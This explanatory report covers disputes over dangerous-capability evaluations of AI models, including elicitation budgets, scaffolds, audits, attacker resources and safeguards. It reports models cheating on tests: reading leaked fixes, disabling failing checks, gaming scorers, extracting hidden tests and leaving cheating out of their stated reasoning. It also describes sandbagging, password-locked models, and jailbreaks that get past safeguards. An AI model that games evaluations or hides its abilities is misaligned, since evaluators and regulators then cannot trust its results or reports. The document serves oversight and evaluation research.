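They combined larger token budgets with the session summaries and repeated answers described earlier. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half they confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition.

The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The starting budget is the top of the range that other evaluators typically use. The last column compares a model's first answer with the best of all its answers. The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some of the gain twice.

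| Benchmark | Budget increase, in tokens | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
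| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Nearly doubling the budget barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro, and even a budget hundreds of times larger hardly helped on HealthBench. Average scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rose a lot, but the gains varied greatly from model to model. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so each one accounts for more than 8 percentage points.

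Letting models try again helped on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. This difference could matter in a dispute about whether the regulator's test was fair, because an attacker can run code to see whether it works, but someone asking a difficult scientific question may be unable to check the answer.

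AISI also reported gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam with up to 5 million. It did not state whether these gains were relative or in percentage points. The Humanity's Last Exam figure must be relative if it describes the same average results as the table, where a much larger increase in budget added only 11.9 points. The models ended at about 42% on that benchmark, so a relative gain of 22% would mean that they started at about 34% and gained roughly 8 points.

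The figure for software is less clear, but AISI probably used the same measure for both. The models solved about two thirds of the software tasks with the largest budgets, so a relative gain of 25% would be about 13 points. This is consistent with the tiny software gains in the table, which start from much larger budgets. On TerminalBench, for example, the usual limits range from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. A retest with a larger budget could raise a developer's score much more if the developer had first tested at the bottom of that range rather than the top.

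### Better scaffolds and further training

A stronger retest can also change the scaffold while keeping the budget modest. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. In the simplest, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a complete plan before it started. Five models attempted 139 questions three times with each scaffold.

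Starace found that the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points when runs that hit a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. Part of the difference may come from the web tools, which differed between the simplest scaffold and the other two. This makes it harder to say why the scores changed, but it matters less in a dispute over what the model can do, because tools are part of elicitation.

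Further training can bring out abilities that no prompt or scaffold has found. This effect is difficult to study on ordinary models because nobody knows which abilities they have but don't show. So researchers hide an ability on purpose and test which methods recover it. They often use *password-locked* models, which they train to perform well at some task only when the prompt contains a particular password.

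*The Elicitation Game* compares several methods on models of this kind. It also introduces a tougher version based on circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts the internal activity a model would use for a task. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, failed on both. On code-writing tasks, only further training recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. The results also suggest that combining methods works better than using one alone.

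Unlocking a hidden ability can take little training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, even when they covered only some of the tasks the researchers had locked. Rewarding good answers without demonstrations often worked too, but less reliably.

These experiments show that a developer who tried only prompts could miss an ability that a regulator would find with a little training. They don't show how common hidden abilities are, because locked models may differ from models that underperform for ordinary reasons. A negative finding is even weaker evidence if the model deliberately underperforms.

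### What published claims leave out

In an audit that first appeared in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor found that academic papers leave out many details besides the reasoning setting. Of the 3,052 papers whose full text they could assess, only 36 (about 1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model. While 72% of papers described their prompts, just 18% gave the date of the test. Of the papers testing a model that could use tools, only 5.6% disclosed whether it had access to them.

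Among papers that tested reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Someone who reads only the abstract might take a weak test of an old model as evidence that no AI can do the task.

The share of papers that disclosed every relevant setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to only 3% in early 2026. Reports from AI companies and benchmark designers also have gaps. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks they used, including company announcements and public leaderboards, and 42 gave no token budget.

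Missing details do not make a result wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they point out that a better model or setup might have failed too. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the best available at the time than papers with positive conclusions did. They found no clear difference, so the audit doesn't support the idea that researchers who report failures have mostly chosen worse models. But because of the missing details, readers often can't tell whether a reported failure would recur with a better model or setup.

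### When more elicitation does not help

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving before they had used the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, so a larger budget would not have helped. McFadyen and colleagues examined failed attempts on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and found that at least 92% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, while few ended because it ran out of tokens.

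The meaning of a flat curve depends on its height. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both stopped improving before they reached 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had completed few steps and appeared to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had completed most of them and had little left to gain. Only a low plateau supports a developer's claim that the capability is absent, and another scaffold might still raise it.

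A method that helps one model can hurt another. On average, splitting a fixed budget across ten separate attempts worked better than spending it on one long attempt. But on FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget, probably because each attempt became too short. AISI also found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises as models waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

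The scoring method also makes gains look more dependable than they are. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, so a larger budget could never lower the score. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting the best answer makes sense if the attacker can recognise it, but overstates the danger if the attacker has to rely on the model's last answer.

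A developer can use these curves to defend a negative finding. Suppose the developer in the story had reported scores of 11%, 12% and 12% at budgets of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens. The regulator could still question the scaffold, but would have little reason to blame the budget. Scores of 4%, 12% and 20% would also all be below the 30% threshold, but they rise by 8 points with each tenfold increase in budget. If that continued, the model would cross the threshold with about 18 times the largest budget. For this reason, AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve are still getting harder as the budget grows.

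## How a finding that a capability is present can be wrong

A developer can challenge a positive finding by arguing that some of the recorded successes were false. In the story, if the developer shows that nine of the regulator's 38 successes were false, the score drops to 29, just below the threshold, without anyone running the model again.

A recorded success can be false for several reasons, and rerunning the evaluation exactly exposes only some of them, because the rerun repeats any faults in the original tasks, scaffold and scoring.

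| What went wrong | Evidence that exposes it | Would a faithful rerun expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model cheated | Transcripts, compared with the rules and the intended solution | Usually not, because the loophole is still there |
| The model found a leaked answer during the test | Transcripts and the files the model could reach | No |
| The model saw the tasks in training | Fresh tasks, or a search of the training data | No |
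| The scoring was faulty | A check of the answers by hand | No |
| A person gave the model hints | The full prompts and messages | Only if the hints were not part of the written procedure |
| The tester used the wrong model version | Version records from both sides | Only if the rerun uses the right version |
| Further training taught the skill | The training data, and the same training given to a weaker model | No |
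| The tester got lucky after many attempts | A full count of runs, including failures | Usually |

### How often models cheat

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests AI models. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. Under this definition, a model can cheat without knowing that it has broken a rule. CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that the measurement fails when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood.

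CAISI searched the transcripts of its own past tests and found two main kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that reveals the answer. In *grader gaming*, it passes the automatic scoring without doing the task. On Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises from old competitions, some models looked up published walkthroughs. On SWE-bench Verified, where models must fix bugs in real software, one model read later versions of the code that already contained the fix, and another switched off a check that was failing. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, models had to attack a server through a particular flaw, but some knocked it offline by cruder means, and the scorer accepted this.

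CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, it found models looking up newer code in 0.1% of logs and gaming the scorer in 0.2%. CAISI treats all of these figures as lower bounds. They are also averages over several models, which can hide differences between models. According to CAISI, every case of scorer-gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which did it on 5 of 498 tasks, or about 1% of its attempts and five times the average. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so a faithful rerun of those tasks would probably have produced the same false successes.

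CAISI used language models to search its transcripts because there were too many for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three reviewer models read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what to count and what to ignore, the score, and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and pointed to the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, after people had confirmed the successful ones. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that reviewers without the intended solution often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, especially in hacking exercises, where the hidden text can be almost anywhere. A developer auditing a regulator's result should therefore ask for the intended solutions as well as the transcripts.

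The British institute found that attempts to cheat are much more common than CAISI's figures for successful cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, used an automated monitor to search hacking tests for actions that the rules prohibited or that fell outside the task. All five models attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

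An attempt to cheat does not always produce a false success. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and as far as AISI knows, no model has successfully cheated in the results it has reported. AISI also found that asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. An auditor therefore has to look at what the model did rather than rely on its explanation.

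In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates of cheating. They gave 22 models 23 Cybench exercises and internet access, and ran each model under three sets of instructions. With no rule against cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. A plain instruction to solve the exercise legitimately reduced this to 30 of 204 (14.7%), and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced it to 11 of 185 (5.9%). Without a rule, the average pass rate was 41.5% counting all passes and 26.1% counting only clean ones, so it would meet a 30% threshold only if passes that involved cheating were included.

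The 37.1% probably overstates the share of false successes. Kouremetis and colleagues counted every pass in which the model showed signs of cheating, which would include a pass where it searched for a published answer, found nothing and then solved the exercise honestly. CAISI counted only successes that resulted from cheating. The conditions also made cheating unusually easy, since many solutions to these exercises are on the internet.

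Their results also show that a success achieved by cheating is weak evidence that a model either has or lacks a capability. With no rule against cheating, GPT-5.4 passed 10 of the 23 exercises, but only 2 (9%) without cheating. With the plain instruction, it passed 11, including 9 (39%) without cheating. An auditor who rightly rejected the eight cheated successes in the first test could still have wrongly concluded that the model was below a 30% threshold. Each exercise was run only once under each instruction, so luck may explain part of the difference, but a model that takes a shortcut can clearly be capable of succeeding without it.

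### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can be common enough to make a test almost useless. In June 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR reports its results as a *time horizon*, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. The testers set up the model on a small group of practice tasks, then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger group. They fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Software and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several human reviewers check them. METR normally counts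 cheating as failure.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task its submissions drew out information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
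| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and GPT-5.4's results on Cybench show why that may be wrong. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have solved all of them honestly, and it produces an estimate far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers measurements with this suite unreliable. Dropping the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

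If a rule had set the threshold at 24 hours, the estimate would have been below it when METR counted cheating as failure and above it under the other two methods. Rerunning the same tasks would not have helped, because the model would have met the same loopholes. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so it would probably have learned more from clarifying the rules and repairing the tasks than from another six runs of the originals.

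METR instead relied on the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This negative finding is reasonable, but the evidence for it is less direct than the test was supposed to provide. The scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and a long-term trend is little help in predicting a sudden jump.

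METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would only look for confidential information. METR states that it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

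METR had accepted the same review condition for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The terms were somewhat different for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers at least knew that this evidence was missing, but they still could not check it.

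### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

Leaked answers are hard to catch by rerunning a test, since the model can find or remember them again. If the leak is in the test itself, testers can often find it in the transcripts. CAISI discovered that it had accidentally left the answer to one Cybench exercise in a configuration file, where models had found it. Testers can also remove the suspected source and see whether scores fall. CAISI reports that when another evaluator, Scale AI, blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15%.

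If the model saw the tasks in training, it may solve them without looking anything up, so the transcript may show nothing wrong. The usual remedy is to write new tasks. Suppose the regulator in the story writes 100 new exercises and the model solves only 14, compared with 38 of the originals. The developer would have a good argument that the model had memorised some of the originals, provided somebody showed that the new exercises were no harder, for example by giving both sets to people who had seen neither. The developer can also search its own training data for the original exercises, which the regulator may not be able to do.

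Testers can estimate how often their set-up produces false successes by including tasks that no model can solve honestly, so that any pass must be false. According to CAISI, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated on most of them. Impossible tasks help detect false findings of capability, just as Kaur's positive controls help detect missed capabilities. If a regulator had run 50 of them without a single pass, it would have a much stronger answer to a developer's complaint that the model had cheated.

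Scoring errors can occur even when the model has done nothing wrong. A scorer may accept an incomplete answer, or check the result without checking how the model achieved it, as happened on CVE-Bench. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post from the benchmark's developers, ddkang reports that models' success rates fell after two major fixes to the tasks and scoring.

Corrections can also raise a score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports problems in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

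Kirgis and colleagues measured how often 13 models got a task right on all five attempts. The average was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% after they removed the flawed tasks. An audit requested by a developer may therefore find exercises wrongly marked as failed as well as ones wrongly marked as passed. If an audit of the regulator's test struck out nine successes but found two legitimate solutions among the 62 recorded failures, the score would be 31, and the positive finding would still stand.

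### Hints and model versions

A tester can help a model without meaning to, by mentioning the right tool in the instructions or answering a question halfway through the run. A full transcript shows both kinds of help, because it includes the instructions and every message the model received. If the tester improvised the hint, the model may fail a faithful rerun without it, but a hint in the standard prompt will help the model again. CAISI now puts its rules in clearly labelled blocks and keeps hints out of them, which makes it easier to see what help a model got.

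A success achieved with hints may still be valid if the rule concerns what a skilled attacker could do with the model, since such an attacker might give the same advice. Hints matter more if the finding is that the model can carry out an attack alone.

Evaluators and regulators can mix up versions of a model, partly because evaluators often receive several. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its safeguards. AISI often tests models with the developers' protective filters switched off to measure the underlying ability. A success on such a version can be good evidence about that ability, but it is a mistake for the regulator to report it as something the public version will do. Version numbers, dates and access records should settle most of these disputes, and the developer will usually have better records than the regulator.

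### Training that teaches instead of eliciting

Disputes are harder to settle when the regulator has trained the model further. Suppose the regulator trains the model on 5,000 worked solutions to hacking exercises, and its score rises from 12% to 38%. The training may have elicited an ability the model already had, or taught it a new one. If it taught the ability, the developer can reasonably complain that the regulator built the dangerous model itself. Repeating the test would not show which happened, because the same training would have the same effect.

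The amount of training and how widely its effects spread both help show whether training taught a model a capability or revealed one it already had. A few demonstrations were often enough to unlock the password-locked models, and so few could hardly have taught them so much. If the regulator's model needed thousands of examples and improved only on exercises that closely resembled them, teaching would be a better explanation.

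A further check would be to give the same training to a weaker model that everyone agrees lacks the ability. If the weaker model also reached 38%, the skill probably came from the training data. If it stayed near 12%, the original model must have contributed something, though that might be an ability to learn quickly rather than an existing ability to hack.

Who can train the model determines how much it matters whether the regulator's training taught a capability or elicited an existing one. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, an attacker can download them and repeat that training. The rule might then sensibly include such training in the elicitation set, and the capability would be present either way. If attackers can only use the model through the developer's website and cannot train it, the model they use lacks the newly taught skill.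 An existing skill would still be a concern, because somebody might later find a prompt that brings it out.

### Luck across many runs

Even a good test will sometimes produce a false positive, and the chance of getting at least one grows if the regulator repeats the test. Suppose a capability is absent and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly finding it, as in the earlier examples. The chance of no false positives in 20 independent tests is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one is about 33%.

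A regulator who ran 20 tests and published only a positive result would make the evidence look much stronger than it was. A single positive result on the earlier test with a 40% detection rate multiplies the odds that the capability is present by 20. Twenty such tests would almost certainly produce at least one positive if the capability were present, but also 33% of the time if it were absent, so learning that at least one was positive should multiply the odds by only about 3. Someone who initially thought the capability was 20% likely to be present should then put it at 43%, compared with 83% if the test had been run only once and come back positive.

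The full count can reverse the conclusion. If the capability were present, about eight of the 20 tests should have been positive. Exactly one positive is about 560 times more likely if the capability is absent than if it is present. The regulator could reply that it had tried 20 different scaffolds and only one was effective, in which case 19 failures would not be surprising. An evidence audit of the one positive test would help, because if its successes were real and numerous enough to meet the threshold, the other 19 results would not matter.

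Declaring the number of tests in advance lets both sides allow for chance positives. The regulator could commit to 20 tests and find the capability present only if at least two were positive, which would reduce the risk of a false finding from 33% to 6%. Requiring three would reduce it to 0.7%. But a higher threshold makes it easier to miss a capability that is hard to bring out. If each test had only a 10% chance of detecting the capability, 20 tests would produce at least one positive 88% of the time but at least two only 61% of the time.

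Alternatively, the regulator could run its 20 tests and, if any were positive, run one more with new exercises to confirm the result. A false finding would then require a false positive in both stages, and the chance of that is 33% × 2%, or about 0.7%. If the confirmation test detected a real capability 95% of the time, the regulator would lose few true findings. It would have to declare the number of confirmation tests too, since five tries would raise the risk of a false finding to about 3%.

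The confirmation test has to use new exercises because reusing the old ones can repeat the original error. If a leaked answer caused the first false positive, the same exercises would very likely produce another, and the risk would stay close to 33%. METR already uses a version of this safeguard by adjusting its set-up on practice tasks and measuring performance on others.

All of these figures assume that the tests are independent, but AI agents can sometimes make one test affect another. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 hacking runs in July 2026 in which the agents had internet access. One agent left instructions and other material online, and later agents found and used them. A tester who counted those later runs as independent successes would have overstated the evidence, and a rerun might have benefited from the same material.

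Luck can also matter within a single test. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each given ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises, and counted an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. If 0.3% of attempts produced a false success, the rate CAISI found on Cybench, a model would wrongly get credit for about two exercises. Guessing seems to cause few false successes. CAISI saw models guess at the hidden text in many Cybench runs, but the guesses never worked. AISI looked for transcripts so short that the model must have guessed correctly or the grading must have been broken, and found none. Lucky guesses are much more likely on multiple-choice tests, where choosing at random among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time.

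### Why an audit is usually the developer's best challenge

Most of these faults leave evidence in existing records, so a developer will usually do better with an evidence audit than with another test. An audit can expose cheating, answers found during the test, faulty scoring, hints and confusion over versions. Most of these faults would recur in a faithful rerun, and a weaker retest would not address any of them. The main exceptions are tasks the model saw in training, which require fresh tasks or a search of the training data, and skills the regulator may have taught it, which require a comparison with another model.

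An audit still takes work. Many of AISI's transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, so the regulator's 38 successes could easily fill 380,000 words. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading existing transcripts is nonetheless cheaper than running more evaluations, and that AI reviewers can do much of it. They recommend that auditors first decide what they want to find out. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts there, and gives the example of whether an evaluation worked as intended. The auditors then need the complete instructions and the actions that followed, and they should test any AI reviewer against human judgments. They should also check whether the cheating occurred in runs that passed, because cheating in failed runs cannot have inflated the score.

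Reviewers will not always agree. When Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of flawed τ-Bench tasks with one from a team at Amazon, the two lists matched on 41 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as flawed, but Kirgis and colleagues agreed with only 23 of those judgments. These reviewers were looking for flawed tasks, not cheating, but a developer who relied on an AI reviewer alone to detect cheating might still reject too many genuine successes. Regulators are developing common methods, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to build transcript-review tools and check that they work.

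The regulator may also reply that a success counts however the model achieved it, because real attackers do not follow the rules of a test. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a test is supposed to predict what a model will do elsewhere. An auditor should therefore ask whether the shortcut would exist outside the test. A published walkthrough for an old competition exercise won't help anyone break into a hospital's network, but the public documentation for the hospital's software might, so the auditor should not strike out a success just because the model looked something up.

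Frequent cheating weakens the claim that positive findings are hard to refute, but how much depends on the test. In a test with open internet access, public exercises and no rule against cheating, 37.1% of successes might be false. At that rate, about 24 of the regulator's 38 successes would remain, and the positive finding would fail. If only 5.9% were false, about 36 would remain. The earlier calculations used a 2% false positive rate, which is plausible only for a carefully checked test. At a rate of 20%, a positive result would multiply the odds that the capability is present by 2 instead of 20.

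Cheating rates also change between model generations. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This should make their successes easier to trust, although AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways harder to detect.

A positive finding may be quite easy to refute if it hasn't been audited, but it remains hard to refute once it has survived a careful audit. In either case, a weaker retest that fails to show the capability is no better as evidence. If an audit disqualifies nine of the 38 successes, the developer has refuted the regulator's finding that the capability is present, but hasn't proved that it is absent. The model might still be able to solve 30 exercises legitimately, and showing that it can't would require the same broad search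 as any other negative finding.

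## Disputes over whether a demonstrated capability matters

A developer may accept that all 38 of the regulator's successes were real and still object to what the regulator wants to do about them. It can argue that no plausible attacker could put as much effort into eliciting the capability as the regulator did, or that breaking into practice computers is a poor guide to breaking into real ones. It can also argue that attackers could do as much with other tools, or that the safeguards on the public version would stop them.

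In each of these arguments, the developer concedes that the model can solve 38 exercises, so a retest that scored 12% would add nothing to its case. It needs evidence about attackers' resources, real targets, rival tools or safeguards. The regulator can't answer by repeating the 38% result, since nobody disputes it.

### Which attackers the testers stand in for

Redwood Research breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one, draws out the model's best performance, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the risk in real use. When the concern is human misuse, checking that limit means comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each member is probably more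 skilled. If the team fails, the terrorists would probably fail too, but a foreign intelligence agency might still succeed.

The choice of elicitation set builds this comparison into the rule. If the rule counts only the methods open to a particular class of attacker, it tests whether someone with that class's skill, money and access can make the model do the task, rather than whether the model can do it at all. In the earlier notation, each class of attacker *a* has its own set *E(a)*, and the capability is present for that class if *p(m, e)* reaches the threshold for some method *e* in *E(a)*.

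Well-funded attackers can usually do anything that poorer ones can. If an amateur's methods succeed, an intelligence agency could therefore probably succeed too, and if a thorough search with an agency's resources finds nothing, that is good evidence that amateurs would also fail. But a success that used an agency's resources doesn't show whether an amateur could do the same.

Suppose a rule covers three kinds of attacker, and the regulator might have reached 38% in one of two ways. The figures are illustrative.

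| How the regulator reached 38% | Amateur with $5,000 and ordinary customer access | Criminal group with $500,000 and ordinary customer access | Intelligence agency with $50 million that might steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scaffold, $100 a run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Retraining by specialists, $2 million plus a copy of the weights | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

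Irregular paid roughly $100 a run for its hardest challenges. At that price, the amateur can afford 50 attempts. If ten real computers were as easy to attack as the exercises, and each attempt had an independent 38% chance of success, the amateur could try each computer once for $1,000 and have a 99% chance of breaking into at least one, which the developer could hardly call unrealistic.

The retraining is different because the amateur has neither the money nor the weights for it. The developer can fairly say that the retraining's success doesn't show what an amateur could do. To show that the capability is absent for amateurs, the developer would still have to search the methods that $5,000 can buy.

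Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that limits on attackers' resources make sense only when the attacker is a person. Redwood treats a model acting on its own as a separate problem, in which something the model encounters in use triggers behaviour that the tests missed. One remedy is to train the model to do its best on some dangerous tasks and then test it on others. The results give an upper limit on the model's capability only if any holding back on the test tasks would also have appeared in training, and if the training removed it. Redwood gives the example of a developer who trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others, including one that tests for collusion. If the model held back only on collusion, the training would not have removed that habit, regardless of the resources available to human attackers.

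### Why the set is hard to close

A list of what attackers can do goes out of date as methods improve. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes AgentFlow, an automated search for better scaffolds. The same model solved between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it used. Using a model whose weights anyone can download, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a real web browser, two of them critical.

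That search used 192 AI chips for seven days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the search costs about $65,000, which is too much for the amateur in the table but easily affordable for the criminal group. Anyone who later obtains the finished scaffold can skip the search. *Restricting the Model* accepts that lack of expertise holds back the typical attacker but argues that it hardly affects organised criminals and state-backed groups, who are the main concern of policy.

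Redwood suggests testing under current conditions and retesting as scaffolds and training methods advance. This works while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because a developer who notices a dangerous improvement can still respond, for instance by restricting access.

The developer can't recall the weights once it has published them. Redwood doubts that a developer could ever assemble testers to match the whole machine-learning research community, which can keep working on a published model for years. The cost of retraining also protects much less, because if one well-funded group spends the $2 million and posts the retrained model online, the amateur can run it without paying for the retraining. Every entry in the second row of the table would then be "counts".

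A regulator assessing a model before its weights are published therefore has reason to count some methods that are currently too expensive for most attackers. The developer can fairly answer that no model could pass if the regulator counted every method somebody might one day invent. Defences also change. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says thresholds are hard to set partly because today's advanced capability may become routine defensive practice.

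### Whether the test measures the harm

The developer may object to the tasks instead of the methods. It may argue, for example, that nobody was monitoring the test computers for intruders, while a real company would have noticed the attack and stopped it. The useful response is to add monitoring and test again. If the model scores 38% on unmonitored machines and 5% on monitored ones, the developer's argument is much stronger. But the developer is now claiming that the model lacks the capability for the harder task, and the regulator can try to disprove that with a better scaffold.

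Sometimes the score measures the wrong thing. *Restricting the Model* reports an experiment that sent 225 attacks to each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to see whether they would help with requests they should refuse. An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude and 61% of those on GPT-4o as successes. One of the researchers then read every response the judge had counted. None of Claude's contained instructions that somebody could use to cause harm, while 46% of the attacks on GPT-4o had produced such instructions.

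The judge misread some of Claude's refusals as successes, but other supposed successes were real answers with nothing dangerous in them. A rule that rejected any model with a success rate above 30% would have rejected both Claude and GPT-4o. The 0% figure for Claude depends on one person's reading, and there is no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders put the figure between 2% and 12%, though each still rated GPT-4o considerably worse.

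Testers may also credit a model with work that its scaffold did. In a second experiment from the same paper, a very small model with an elaborate set of tools found all nine flaws planted in a practice program. Without the hand-built parts of the scaffold, the model pointed to two of the vulnerable lines but could not trigger any of the flaws. The researchers had refined the tools against those same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of the model's own ability.

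A developer can check how much a new model adds by putting an older, freely available model into the regulator's scaffold. If the old model scores 36% and the new one 38%, the new one adds only two percentage points. This difference is the new model's *marginal uplift*, meaning what it adds to a user's abilities beyond the tools the user could already get. Low uplift suggests that withholding only the new model would achieve little, though it doesn't make the 38% false.

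### Whether safeguards block the use

Both sides can be right about different versions of a model. Like AISI, CAISI often tests models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026). A 38% score on such a version remains valid even if the public version refuses every exercise.

A developer that says its safeguards work is making a claim of absence, because it means that no method available to attackers gets past them. Such a claim is easier to overturn than a claim of presence. A *jailbreak* is a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that the British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

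A single jailbreak refutes the claim that safeguards are perfect, but it may unlock very little. Even if a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer can lower that chance by spotting the attempts and closing the attacker's account. It loses this option when it publishes the model's weights, since attackers can then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

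### The dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic argued about both safeguards and marginal uplift. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against dangerous hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic did not deny that the underlying model was dangerous, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

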